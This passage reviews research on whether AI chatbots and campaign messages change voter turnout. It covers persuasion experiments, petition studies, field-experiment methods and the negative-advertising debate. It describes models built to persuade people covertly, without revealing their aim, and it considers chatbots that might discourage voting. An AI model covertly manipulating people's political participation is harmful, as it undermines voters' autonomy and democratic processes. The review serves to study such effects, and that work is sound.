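After talking to the opposing model, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting at about 85 on average, and Harris supporters at about 88. If half of each group said 100, the other half must have averaged roughly 70 to 75, so the sample included several hundred people with real doubts about voting, as well as some who said 98 or 99.

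The gap between the models was also largest among people who started below 100, at 4.0 points for Trump supporters (1.2 to 6.9) and 5.2 for Harris supporters (2.3 to 8.0). Encouragement may have raised one group's likelihood, discouragement may have held back the other's, or both. Opponents' overall average did not fall, and those who started at 100 could not rise, so those who started below 100 must on average have reported a slightly higher likelihood after the discouraging chat. Regression to the mean would produce such a rise by itself, so they may still have ended lower than they would have after a neutral conversation.

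The researchers also asked participants what they would do if the election were held that day. The possible answers included not voting for reasons beyond their control, not voting by choice, and not voting in protest. These answers could have separated abstention from a change of candidate, but the published statistical models cover only the chances of choosing Harris and of choosing Trump. A Harris supporter who moves to a protest abstention therefore counts the same as one who moves to a third party. Anyone with the data could count how many people moved to each kind of abstention, and whether more of them had talked to the AI model that discouraged them.

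Even a complete analysis would cover only people who take paid online surveys and agree to discuss politics with an AI. Participants rated their own interest in politics at 61 out of 100 on average. The sample underrepresents people who avoid political news altogether, who are more likely to be irregular voters.

One of the other reviewers pointed out that the study did not measure real behaviour, such as turnout. Participants may still vote after lowering their estimated chance of voting from 70 to 60, or fail to vote after leaving it at 100. The experiment is evidence of what people say they will do when asked immediately after a conversation that most of them would never have started themselves.

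### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people actually did in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. They assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as proportional representation, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes to a model that tried to get them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth were in a control group and talked about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics.

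Signing took some effort because people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, talking to the persuasive model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. People also became more willing to support the organization with money:

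- They gave it 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.
- In the first experiment, they were 11.3 points less likely to redirect the money they had raised for it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator.
- In the second, they were 6.1 points more likely to choose it as the recipient of 25 pence.
- They clicked a button 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to raise money for it. This last effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

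The researchers had a neutral control, so they could have detected a fall in signing, but every persuasive version of the model encouraged people to act. The experiments show that a conversation can mobilize people, but they don't measure how easily one could discourage people from acting.

The experiments also provide the clearest case so far of participation changing far more than preference. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 of a standard deviation, a small shift, while signing rose by nearly 20 points. Most of the new signatures presumably came from people who already agreed with the petition but would not otherwise have got around to signing it. If a chat can prompt that much action with so little change of opinion, it seems reasonable to worry that a different chat could prevent action with equally little change of opinion.

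### Do larger effects on opinion mean larger effects on action?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared versions of the persuasive chat to check whether models that changed opinions more also changed behaviour more. If so, a cheap attitude survey could replace a test of participation.

The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type. For each, the researchers estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically zero. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

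These correlations are based on very few points. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.47 to 0.55. With eight conditions, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Each point also has sampling error, since about 1,000 people tried each strategy in the second experiment, and such error tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

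A correlation across conditions shows whether the chats that changed minds most also produced the most signatures. Even if they didn't, the people who became more supportive within any one condition could still have been the most likely to sign.

Comparing the strategies the models used provides better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the models to give people information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. Signing rose by about the same amount in both cases, by 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, information about the issue was again among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to make a concrete plan for when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine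 all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Similarly, conditions in which participants reported learning more had larger effects on support for the petition (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The correlations with support show that 15 or even eight conditions are enough to detect a strong relationship. The lack of one for signing is therefore informative, though it would be more so with 50 conditions.

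These results don't show that opinion and action never move together. Every strategy was meant to get people to sign, and every one increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. That narrow range leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. Including chats that discouraged signing would make the range much wider. The correlation might then be stronger, or people might keep their opinions but decide not to sign. Experiments in which every model pushed people to sign can't show which would happen.

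Hackenburg and colleagues also found that changes in attitude were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. They checked that this was not just because supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' American results, the people who became more willing to vote were supporters.

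An experiment that recruits mainly undecided people, because they are the easiest to persuade, could miss a demobilizing effect because few of them would have participated anyway. Suppose that 40 of every 100 supporters of a petition would sign it without any persuasion, but only four of every 100 other people would. A discouraging chat that halves signing in both groups would remove 20 signatures per 100 supporters but only two per 100 other people.

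A 20-point increase in petition signatures is no reason to expect an increase anywhere near that size in turnout. Participants could sign within a minute of the conversation, on the same device, during a session the researchers were paying for, whereas a voter has to remember her intention for days or weeks and may have to register and travel. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the actions they measured required little of participants and that it may be difficult to get people to talk to such a model outside a paid survey.

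### A chatbot that only informs

Most voters who consult a chatbot want information, and nobody has instructed the model to persuade them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested how this kind of use affects participation. They built a chatbot on GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and supplied it with California's official voter guide. In October 2024, less than four weeks before the election, 1,463 Californians used either the chatbot or an online copy of the guide to answer questions about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes.

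On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, the chatbot cut the share of wrong answers from 24% to about 11%, and people answered each one seven seconds faster. They were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. People with the chatbot seemed more curious, too. When they could look into a question of their own, they spent 20 seconds (80%) longer on it, and at the end of the survey about 12% of them clicked through to information on another measure, compared with 7% of those who had the guide.

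Under Riker and Ordeshook's equation, a tool like this should lower the cost of voting, which includes the effort of working out how to vote on a complicated measure. It might also discourage some people from voting, since a voter who learns that she had misunderstood the measure may decide to leave it to others. When Ash and colleagues asked participants after the election, they found no statistically significant difference in self-reported turnout between the two groups.

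This doesn't prove that chatbots that inform voters have no effect on turnout. The comparison group had the voter guide, so the study measures the difference between two ways of getting the same information. If both made people more eager to vote, or both tired them out, the difference could still be zero. The chatbot's advantage was also short-lived. A week after the first survey, and almost three weeks before election day, the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz without access to either source.

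The sample had also shrunk by 37.6%, with only 913 of the original participants answering the survey after the election. If they were split evenly between two groups and about 80% of each group reported voting, the margin of error on the difference would be around five percentage points either way. A three-point drop in turnout caused by the chatbot could easily have gone undetected.

Dropout is a bigger worry than the sample size, because people who lose interest in an election may well lose interest in a survey about it. Suppose each group starts with 730 people, and the chatbot leads 30 of them to give up on both voting and the study. The rest of that group would report normal turnout because the 30 abstainers would be missing from the data. Similar dropout rates in both groups are only partly reassuring, since the people who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other. Official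 voting records would have covered everyone the researchers could match to a registration, including those who never opened the last survey.

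## How do field experiments measure turnout?

American election offices record who voted in each election, but not whom they voted for. Researchers can get this information from a voter file, which lists registered voters and the elections each one voted in.

A field experiment on turnout takes place during a real election. Researchers draw names from the voter file and randomly assign people or households to get a message or nothing. Canvassers, callers or the postal service then deliver the message. After the election, the researchers look up everyone in the official records, including people who never opened the door, and compare turnout in the two groups.

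Without random assignment, comparing turnout among people a campaign contacted and people it didn't can be badly misleading. Campaigns know from voter files who usually votes, and they often concentrate on those people. Gerber and Green (2016), in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, make this criticism of an influential 1993 book by Steven Rosenstone and John Mark Hansen, which used national surveys to estimate that campaign contact made people about ten percentage points more likely to vote. Some of that gap probably existed because campaigns chose to contact people who were already more likely to vote. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would raise a similar problem, since people who ask a chatbot about the candidates are presumably already interested in the election.

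### New Haven and Michigan

Modern field experiments on turnout began in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, assigned about 30,000 registered voters to different combinations of canvassing, mail and phone calls, all with nonpartisan messages. Canvassing raised turnout by eight percentage points among the people it reached. Each piece of mail, up to three per household, added half a point, and phone calls added nothing.

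The original phone result, which implied that calls lowered turnout by five points, led to a long dispute. The political scientist Kosuke Imai argued that the experiment had departed from its random assignment, and calculated that the calls had greatly increased turnout. Gerber and Green (2005), in *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings*, corrected errors in their data but stood by their conclusion that brief calls do not raise turnout. In 2002 they had also run a much larger test of commercial phone banks in Iowa and Michigan, assigning 60,000 people to be called and more than a million to a control group. Those calls gained about one vote for every 280 conversations. The apparent five-point drop was therefore probably due to chance or faulty data, either of which could also make a harmless chatbot appear to lower turnout.

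The best-known experiment in the field took place before Michigan's August 2006 primary. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) narrowed the state's official list of voters to 180,002 households. They corrected or removed faulty records and left out households likely to vote by absentee ballot or to choose the Democratic primary, which had no important statewide contests. They also removed people who had not voted in November 2004, because many might have moved or died.

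The researchers then sorted the households into the order in which postal carriers walk their routes and divided them into 10,000 blocks of 18. In each block, a computer randomly assigned two households to each of four mailings and left the other ten as controls, so all the groups had the same mix of neighbourhoods. The mailings went out 11 days before the primary, and all four urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

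| Mailing | Households | Turnout | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 99,999 | 29.7% | – |
| Civic duty only | about 20,000 | 31.5% | +1.8 |
| Adds "You are being studied!" | about 20,000 | 32.2% | +2.5 |
| Adds the household's own voting record | about 20,000 | 34.5% | +4.8 |
| Adds the neighbours' voting records too | about 20,000 | 37.8% | +8.1 |

The last two mailings also promised an updated chart after the election, so recipients knew that their family or neighbours would find out whether they had voted. In Riker and Ordeshook's equation, this raises D, the reward for doing one's duty, by adding the approval or disapproval of other people. The mailing with the neighbours' records cost $1.93 per additional vote, compared with roughly $20 for a typical canvassing campaign at the time. Many of its recipients phoned to demand removal from the mailing list, but turnout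 in the group still rose by eight percentage points, so annoyance with a message is a poor guide to whether it will keep people from voting.

### When most people don't get the message

Many people are out when a canvasser knocks, and many don't answer the phone. Researchers therefore report two effects. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in turnout between everyone assigned to treatment and everyone assigned to control, whether or not they were reached. The effect among those reached is the average effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it.

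Intention-to-treat effect = turnout of everyone assigned to treatment − turnout of everyone assigned to control

Effect among those reached = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share of the treatment group reached

Suppose the control and treatment groups each have 10,000 people. In the control group 4,000 vote, and in the treatment group 4,100 do, so the intention-to-treat effect is one percentage point. If canvassers reached only 2,000 people, or 20% of the treatment group, those 2,000 must account for all 100 extra votes. The effect among those reached is 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 percentage points.

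Comparing the people canvassers reached with those they missed gives a biased estimate, because people who are easy to reach also tend to vote more. Suppose that without canvassing, 50% of the easy-to-reach people and 37.5% of the others would have voted, which averages to the control group's 40%. Canvassing raises turnout among the easy-to-reach people to 55%, a true effect of 5 points. Comparing them with the unreached people would give an effect of 17.5 points, and comparing them with the whole control group would give 15. In some experiments before 1998, researchers made mistakes of this kind, either by dropping the people they had failed to reach or by counting them in the control group.

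The division gives the right answer only under several assumptions:

- The assignment is random, and the researchers look up both groups' votes in the same way.
- Being assigned to treatment affects turnout only through the contact itself. If canvassers leave a leaflet at every unanswered door and the leaflet raises turnout there by half a point, the intention-to-treat effect in the example becomes 1.4 points. Dividing by 0.20 then gives 7 points, although a conversation still adds only 5.
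- One person's assignment does not change whether somebody else votes.
- Nobody in the control group gets the treatment. If some people do, researchers divide by the difference between the two groups' contact rates, and also have to assume that nobody avoids the message because they were assigned to get it.

Two canvassing experiments in Gerber and Green's 2016 review show why it helps to report both the intention-to-treat effect and the effect among people reached. In Brownsville, Texas, canvassers reached 22% of the people assigned to canvassing, and turnout was 34.9% in that group and 33.3% in the control group. In Kansas City, canvassers reached 62.7%, and turnout was 33.5% in the assigned group and 29.1% in the control group. The intention-to-treat effect was much larger in Kansas City (4.4 points) than in Brownsville (1.6 points), but the effects among people reached were similar, at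 about 7.0 and 7.3 points. Most of the difference between the cities was therefore probably due to contact rates rather than how persuasive the canvassers were.

The same arithmetic applies when a chatbot lowers turnout. If a company offers voters a chatbot and 20% of them use it, a one-point drop in overall turnout means that conversations with the chatbot lowered turnout among its users by five points. The harm to the electorate is still one point, because 80% of voters never used it.

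### The placebo design

Dividing by a small contact rate also multiplies the uncertainty. If the intention-to-treat effect is 1 point with a margin of error of 1 point, and the contact rate is 20%, the effect among those reached is 5 points with a margin of error of 5. Most people in the comparison never got the message, so they add random variation but no information about its effect.

Some field experiments contact the control group with an unrelated message, so that researchers can compare the people who answered the door in each group. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, used this placebo design before the 2002 primaries in Denver and Minneapolis. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters, and whoever answered heard either an appeal to vote or an appeal to recycle. Turnout was 47.7% among the 279 people who heard about recycling and 56.3% among the 283 who heard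 about voting.

The effect is 8.6 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of about 0.4 to 16.8. If one person in four answers the door, 562 conversations require about 2,250 names. With the same names, the ordinary design would canvass half, leave the other half alone, and divide the difference in turnout by 0.25, the share who answer. The resulting interval would be about twice as wide.

The ordinary and placebo designs perform more similarly if researchers can add any number of uncontacted people to the control group for free, as they often can with a voter file. The two designs then do equally well when a quarter of people answer, and the placebo design does better when fewer do. At higher contact rates the ordinary design does better, because canvassers don't have to spend time on placebo conversations about recycling. *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*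 (Nickerson 2005) discusses the placebo design as one of three ways to preserve precision when fieldwork goes wrong.

A placebo also must not affect turnout. If a conversation about recycling makes people feel more civic-minded and more likely to vote, the experiment will underestimate the effect of the appeal to vote. In *Baseline, Placebo, and Treatment*, Gerber, Green and colleagues (2010) recommend adding a third group that gets no contact at all, which lets researchers check whether the placebo changes turnout and can make the estimates more precise.

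In a chatbot experiment, the placebo is a chat about a neutral topic, such as gardening. This works best if researchers assign the topic only after people have agreed to chat, because politics might attract different people than gardening would. A third group with no chat would show whether talking to a chatbot changes turnout regardless of the topic.

### Why researchers check the records

Many non-voters say that they voted, so researchers can't reliably replace most of this work by asking people whether they did. Gerber and Green's 2016 review cites research by Lynn Vavreck (2007) and by Gerber and David Doherty (2009) as evidence of substantial misreporting. People who wrongly report contact with a campaign are also more likely to misreport voting, which can make campaigns seem more effective than they are.

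Overstatement matters more when it differs between groups, and a message can cause such a difference. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people vote in both groups, and that in the control group ten of the 40 non-voters claim to have voted. Reported turnout there is 70%. A chatbot persuades the other group that voting is nothing to be proud of, so only four of its 40 non-voters claim to have voted. Reported turnout is 64%, and the survey shows a six-point fall that never happened. If the chatbot instead made non-voters more ashamed of staying home, more of them would claim to have voted, which could hide a real fall in turnout.

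Asking people before an election whether they will vote may also affect turnout. In 1984, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues randomly chose 32 students from a group of 60 at Ohio State University and asked them questions that led them to say they would vote in the next day's presidential election. Their turnout was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the other students, although with so few people the margin of error is about as large as the effect. If predicting that they will vote does make people more likely to vote, a survey that asks all participants about their plans before a chat that discourages voting could weaken the chat's effect.

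Validated turnout, meaning turnout checked against official voting records, avoids these problems, but the records contain errors. Gerber and colleagues found missing voting histories, misspelled names, wrong ZIP codes and duplicate entries. Voter files also contain deadwood, which is entries for people who have died or moved away. Deadwood shrinks the intention-to-treat effect, because a letter to someone who no longer lives at the address can't change whether they vote. If a tenth of the entries are deadwood, a two-point effect on everyone else is measured as 1.8 points.

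Matching causes another problem when researchers recruit people first, for example through an online survey, and then look for them in the voter file. Suppose a chat lowers turnout from 60% to 55%, but researchers can find only 80% of participants and count everyone else as a non-voter. Measured turnout is then 48% in one group and 44% in the other, so the five-point fall looks like four. Dropping unmatched participants avoids this shrinkage, but the result then applies only to people with a match, who are probably less likely to have moved recently.

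Failed matches can also bias the comparison if they depend on the treatment. A chat that makes people distrust political institutions might make them less willing to give their full name and address. Researchers can prevent this by collecting those details before the chat.

A voter file lists only registered voters. In Michigan, they were about 75% of those eligible, so the strongest mailing's eight-point effect equals about six points among everyone eligible. An experiment that draws its subjects from the file also can't detect whether a message discourages people from registering, because unregistered people are not in the file.

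Public access to individual voting records is far from universal. In Britain, where many of the largest AI persuasion experiments have taken place, polling staff mark off each voter on a local register. There is no single national file, so researchers have to work with individual local authorities or rely on self-reports. In other countries, privacy rules or the lack of a lasting record can make it impossible to verify who voted.

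### Households, neighbours and friends

People who live together tend to vote or stay home together, so two voters in one household provide less information than two strangers. In the Michigan experiment, everyone in a household got the same mailing, so Gerber and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for similarity within households. Treating every voter as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

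If researchers assign people in groups of m, and the correlation in voting between members of a group is ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they assigned each person separately. With two voters in each household and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5, so a study of 3,000 people is only as precise as one that assigns 2,000 people separately.

Assigning larger groups can make estimates less precise even when the members of each group have little in common. The Kansas City experiment assigned whole precincts, 14 to canvassing and 14 to control, with about 340 voters in each control precinct. A correlation of only 0.01 between voters in the same precinct would multiply the variance by about 4.4, so the 4,779 people in the control group would provide about as much information as 1,100 independent voters.

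Researchers accept this loss of precision partly because messages spread. Nickerson's canvassers spoke to one person in each household, and he also checked whether the other registered voter there had voted. He estimated that 60% of the effect on the first person passed to the second. If an appeal raised turnout by 8.6 points for the person at the door, it would raise the housemate's by about five. A researcher who had put the housemate in the control group would then find an effect of only about 3.5 points.

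It is less clear how far effects spread beyond the household. In *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels*, Dahlgaard et al. summarize earlier experiments in which the effects of mailings spread within households but apparently not between them, while another study found effects spreading among friends. In *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders*, Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson (2025) found that reminders slightly raised turnout among recipients. The effects on the rest of the household depended on who the voters were and when they voted, with only suggestive evidence that some were negative.

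Spillover is hardest to avoid when the message is in a public place. For *Do Billboard Advertisements Increase Voter Turnout?* (2024), Green, Ong and colleagues put nonpartisan messages on about half of 298 American billboards before the 2020 presidential election. Drivers who lived near a control billboard might still have passed one with the message, so the researchers grouped the billboards into 155 geographic clusters and assigned whole clusters to treatment or control. They then used mobile phone location data to estimate how often people in each area would have seen the billboards. Turnout hardly changed, though the effect may have been larger among people who lived close to the messages. Similar precautions would make sense in a chatbot experiment if users share the chatbot's answers with family and friends.

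### How large are typical effects?

The Michigan mailing with the neighbours' records had an unusually large effect. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 American experiments and found much smaller effects for most kinds of contact. They separated major elections (general elections in even-numbered years) from quieter ones such as primaries and local contests. For canvassing and live calls, the last two columns of the table give the effect among people reached, multiplied by the contact rate Mann and Haenschen consider realistic, which is 25–30% for canvassing, 10–12% for volunteer calls and 6% for paid calls.

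| Contact | Among those reached, quiet elections | Among those reached, major elections | Intention-to-treat, quiet elections | Intention-to-treat, major elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 4.6 | 3.1 | about 1.3 | about 0.8 |
| Volunteer calls | 3.6 | 2.3 | about 0.4 | about 0.3 |
| Paid calls | 1.7 | 0.7 | about 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Social pressure mail | – | – | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Other mail | – | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
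| Texts from strangers | – | – | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Canvassing has the largest effect on the people it reaches, but social pressure mail produces more votes per person assigned because it reaches nearly everyone. To match it in a major election, canvassers would have to reach at least 45% of the people assigned to them. Mann and Haenschen estimate that automated calls increase turnout by about 0.6 percentage points in low-profile elections, based on only five experiments. If Kramer's robocall in New Hampshire had an effect of that size in the opposite direction, his nearly 10,000 calls prevented about 60 votes.

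Older averages are broadly similar. Enos and Fowler, in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, cite average intention-to-treat effects from more than 200 experiments of 1.0 percentage point for canvassing, 0.7 for mail and 0.4 for phone calls. They also estimate that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by seven to eight points in the most heavily targeted states, based on a comparison of residents of the same television market on different sides of a state border. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that repeated contact can matter even when one contact has very little effect. A voter who consults a chatbot throughout a campaign may therefore be affected more than a single test conversation would indicate.

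Mobilization is generally harder in major elections because people who still stay home tend to care less about politics, and because other campaigns are already contacting the control group. *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*, a report by Vote Forward, a group that organizes handwritten letters to voters, describes two programmes in the same election. One raised turnout by 0.6 points among people with a baseline turnout (turnout without a letter) of 33%. The other raised it by 0.1 points, too little to interpret, among people with a baseline of 69%. Vote Forward attributes the smaller effect to the higher baseline.

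That explanation is incomplete. In the logistic model, a common statistical model of voting, a small push changes turnout roughly in proportion to t × (1 − t), where t is baseline turnout. This product is 0.22 at a baseline of 33% and 0.21 at 69%, so the same push should have had nearly the same effect in both programmes. At 90% the product is 0.09, and the effect would be less than half as large. The gap in Wisconsin must have other causes, possibly including chance. The first programme's letters went to voters of colour, and the second's went almost entirely to white voters who leaned Democratic. Only the second set of letters quoted the candidates' contrasting opinions, and its recipients may have heard more from the campaigns, which spent over $50 million on that race.

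*Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* combines earlier European studies with two new Danish experiments and finds substantially smaller effects on turnout in Europe than in the United States. The article finds no strong relationship between turnout and the size of the effect on either continent, so Europe's higher turnout does not readily explain the difference.

When turnout is 69%, a mobilizing message can work only on the 31% who would otherwise stay home, and they may be difficult to interest in politics. A discouraging message works on the 69% who would otherwise vote. The difficulty of mobilizing non-voters in major elections therefore doesn't show that voters are harder to discourage in those elections.

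Very few field experiments set out to lower turnout, but the design can detect a fall as well as a rise. Gerber and Green mention one study of canvassing for a local candidate that unexpectedly found a negative effect. They also describe 117 canvassing experiments in California. The treatment group voted at a higher rate than the control group in 77 of them and at no higher rate in the other 40, even though canvassing raises turnout on average. With so many small experiments, some will show a fall by chance, so an isolated negative result is weak evidence of demobilization until someone replicates it.

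## Do negative advertisements keep people from voting?

Negative advertising criticizes an opponent rather than promoting the candidate or cause that pays for it. Political scientists have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether it keeps people from voting. They have tested the idea with laboratory experiments, surveys, election returns and field experiments. On average, the effect on turnout is close to zero, although negative campaigns slightly lower people's political efficacy and trust in government. An attack may also discourage some voters while bringing out others.

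Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Anyone testing whether a language model discourages people from voting has to make many of the same choices about what to measure.

### One advertisement in a newscast

Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994), in *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, started the dispute by showing people a newscast that contained either a positive or a negative campaign advertisement. The recordings were otherwise identical. Negative advertisements lowered intentions to vote by 5% and made viewers more cynical about whether officials and elections respond to ordinary people. McElroy (1996), in *Negative ads turns voters away from polls, study says*, reports that the wider research programme lasted four years and had more than 3,000 participants, who watched a 15-minute tape during real campaigns.

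The researchers chose at random who saw which version, so the viewers' interest in politics can't explain the difference. The laboratory setting is less convincing, because participants probably paid more attention to the advertisement than they would have at home, and soon after seeing it they said whether they would vote. Clinton and Lapinski (2004), in *"Targeted" Advertising and Voter Turnout*, add that such experiments often recruit people through newspaper advertisements and in shopping malls, so the participants may not resemble the electorate.

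Ansolabehere and his co-authors also found that positive advertisements made people more willing to vote. If the 5% is the gap between the positive and negative versions, part of it may come from the positive version encouraging people to vote.

Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) suggested three reasons an attack ad might keep people from voting. Supporters of the attacked candidate may lose enthusiasm and find it easier to stay home than to switch sides. Viewers may become disgusted with both candidates, or the campaign may weaken their sense of civic duty and make the election seem less legitimate. Only the first effect clearly helps the attacker, because it lowers turnout mainly among the opponent's supporters. General disgust would reduce votes for both candidates.

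### The 1992 Senate elections

A drop in people's intention to vote might not affect how many of them vote, so Ansolabehere and his colleagues also studied the 34 Senate races of 1992. They classified each campaign as positive, mixed or negative, and compared turnout and rolloff (the share of voters who voted for president but not for senator) between states.

Turnout was 57.0% of the voting-age population in states with positive campaigns and 49.7% in states with negative ones. After adjusting for other differences between the states, Ansolabehere and Iyengar estimated the gap at 4.5 percentage points, close to the result of the experiments. They also estimated that 6.4 million more people would have voted if every Senate campaign had been positive.

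Wattenberg and Brians (1996), in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, recalculated turnout and rolloff from the complete official returns:

| Campaign tone | States | Turnout, original | Turnout, official | Rolloff, original | Rolloff, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12 | 57.0% | 58.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Mixed | 6 | 52.4% | 50.3% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Negative | 15 | 49.7% | 51.8% | 6.0% | 3.6% |

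Ansolabehere and his colleagues left out absentee ballots because, they said, people cast them before the final wave of advertising. Wattenberg and Brians replied that absentee voters in a national survey were about as likely as other voters to have noticed the advertisements. They also found apparent errors in the original data. In Ohio, which had a negative campaign, rolloff was 9.4% in that data but 2.8% in the official returns, probably because the researchers had omitted Senate votes for minor candidates. The same mistake seems to have raised the figure for Kansas, where the campaign was positive, so not all the errors favoured the demobilization theory.

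The corrections weaken the evidence on rolloff the most. The gap between positive and negative campaigns shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.8, and mixed campaigns now have the highest rolloff, which is hard to explain if negativity causes rolloff.

The raw gap in turnout hardly changes, falling from 7.3 points to 7.1. It loses statistical significance only when Wattenberg and Brians adjust for registration rules and for whether a state had belonged to the Confederacy. Turnout was generally low in the former Confederate states, which included none of the 12 states with positive campaigns, four of the 15 with negative campaigns and two of the six with mixed ones. At least part of the gap is therefore probably due to where the negative campaigns took place.

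With only 33 states, the data can't rule out a real effect either. Ansolabehere and Iyengar found that the closest races were also the most negative, and close races usually bring out more voters. An analysis that ignores closeness could therefore miss some of the turnout lost to negative ads. Wattenberg and Brians left closeness out of their final comparison because it was so strongly correlated with tone that 33 cases were too few to separate their effects reliably.

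Both sides published again in December 1999, when the *American Political Science Review* printed four articles on the subject (listed in Wilson Quarterly's *Do Negative Ads Really Hurt?*). In one, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon repeated that experiments, surveys and election returns all showed that negative ads lower turnout. FORRT's *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists their article as a successful replication and includes no others. But the article came from members of the original team, and dozens of studies of the same idea by other researchers have had mixed results.

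### What viewers remember

Wattenberg and Brians also used the 1992 American National Election Study, a national survey that asked people what they remembered about presidential advertisements. Among those who complained that there were too many negative advertisements, 82% said they had voted, compared with 76% of everyone else. Among those who remembered a specific negative advertisement, 84% said they had voted.

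The difference was largest among people who usually vote least. Among people who had not finished high school, 61% of those who mentioned negative advertisements reported voting, compared with 45% of those who didn't. Among strong partisans, the figures were 91% and 86%.

People who follow politics closely are more likely both to remember advertisements and to vote, so these gaps don't show that the advertisements mobilized anyone. Wattenberg and Brians adjusted for education, interest in the campaign, news habits and other characteristics, and still found a positive association. But their model allows the association to differ by month. For people interviewed in September, mentioning negative advertisements was associated with nearly twice the odds of voting (a coefficient of 0.646 on the log-odds scale). For those interviewed from October onwards, the coefficient was only 0.646 − 0.570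 = 0.076, or about 8% higher odds.

The difference between the months could be due to chance. But Wattenberg and Brians found more exposure to negative advertising in October, so a mobilizing effect should have been easier to find then. The survey is better evidence against a large fall in turnout than for an increase.

Another weakness is that the survey relies on self-reported turnout. Most groups reported turnout well above 52%, Ansolabehere and Iyengar's figure for the voting-age population in 1992. If people who take an interest in advertisements are also more embarrassed to admit they didn't vote, part of the apparent effect comes from misreporting.

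Researchers can avoid relying on viewers' memories by measuring the advertisements themselves. In *A Spot Check*, Finkel and Geer (1998) coded presidential advertisements from 1960 to 1992 and compared their content with national turnout and with whether survey respondents said they had voted. They found that negative advertising had no effect on turnout overall, or among independents, whom Ansolabehere and Iyengar had considered especially vulnerable. They argued that an attack can put some people off voting while giving others useful information or making them care more about the result.

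That period includes only nine presidential elections, and a measure of the national campaign's tone is the same for everyone in a given year. Any other change between elections, such as the lowering of the voting age in 1971, could distort the comparison. Finkel and Geer also found that people who paid the most attention to the media showed the least sign of withdrawing. They took this as evidence against demobilization, since these people were the most likely to have seen the attacks. But people who follow the media closely may also have been the hardest to discourage from voting.

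In another study from 1999, Paul Freedman and Ken Goldstein estimated each person's exposure to negative advertisements from their viewing habits and where campaigns advertised. They found no sign that the advertisements reduced turnout, and later reviewers count the study among those that found higher turnout. Their measure doesn't depend on viewers remembering the advertisements, but campaigns still chose where to advertise, and they tend to spend where they expect a close result.

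### Criticism and mudslinging

A negative advertisement can fairly criticize a senator's voting record or make a false claim about her private life. In *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?*, Kahn and Kenney (1999) argued that voters find relevant criticism useful but are put off by harsh or irrelevant attacks.

Kahn and Kenney tested this on the 30 contested Senate races of 1990, a year with no presidential election to complicate the comparison. They coded 183 television advertisements and 2,400 newspaper articles for criticism of the candidates. To measure mudslinging, they asked campaign managers to describe the main themes of the opposing campaign and of the news coverage. If a manager volunteered that the opponent had run a smear campaign, for example, the race scored higher on a mudslinging scale from 0 to 4. They then compared these measures with whether 2,256 survey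 respondents had voted.

People were more likely to vote where advertisements and news coverage were more critical, and less likely to vote where there was more mudslinging. For someone with a 60% chance of voting, a one-standard-deviation increase in negative advertising corresponds to a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in that chance, and the same increase in mudslinging corresponds to a fall of about the same size.

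Opposite effects like these could explain why other researchers found nothing. Campaigns with more negative advertising usually had more mudslinging too (the correlation was 0.58). When advertising is one standard deviation more negative, mudslinging is on average 0.58 of a standard deviation higher, which reduces the gain from 1.7 points to about 0.7. A researcher with a single measure of negativity might record that as no effect.

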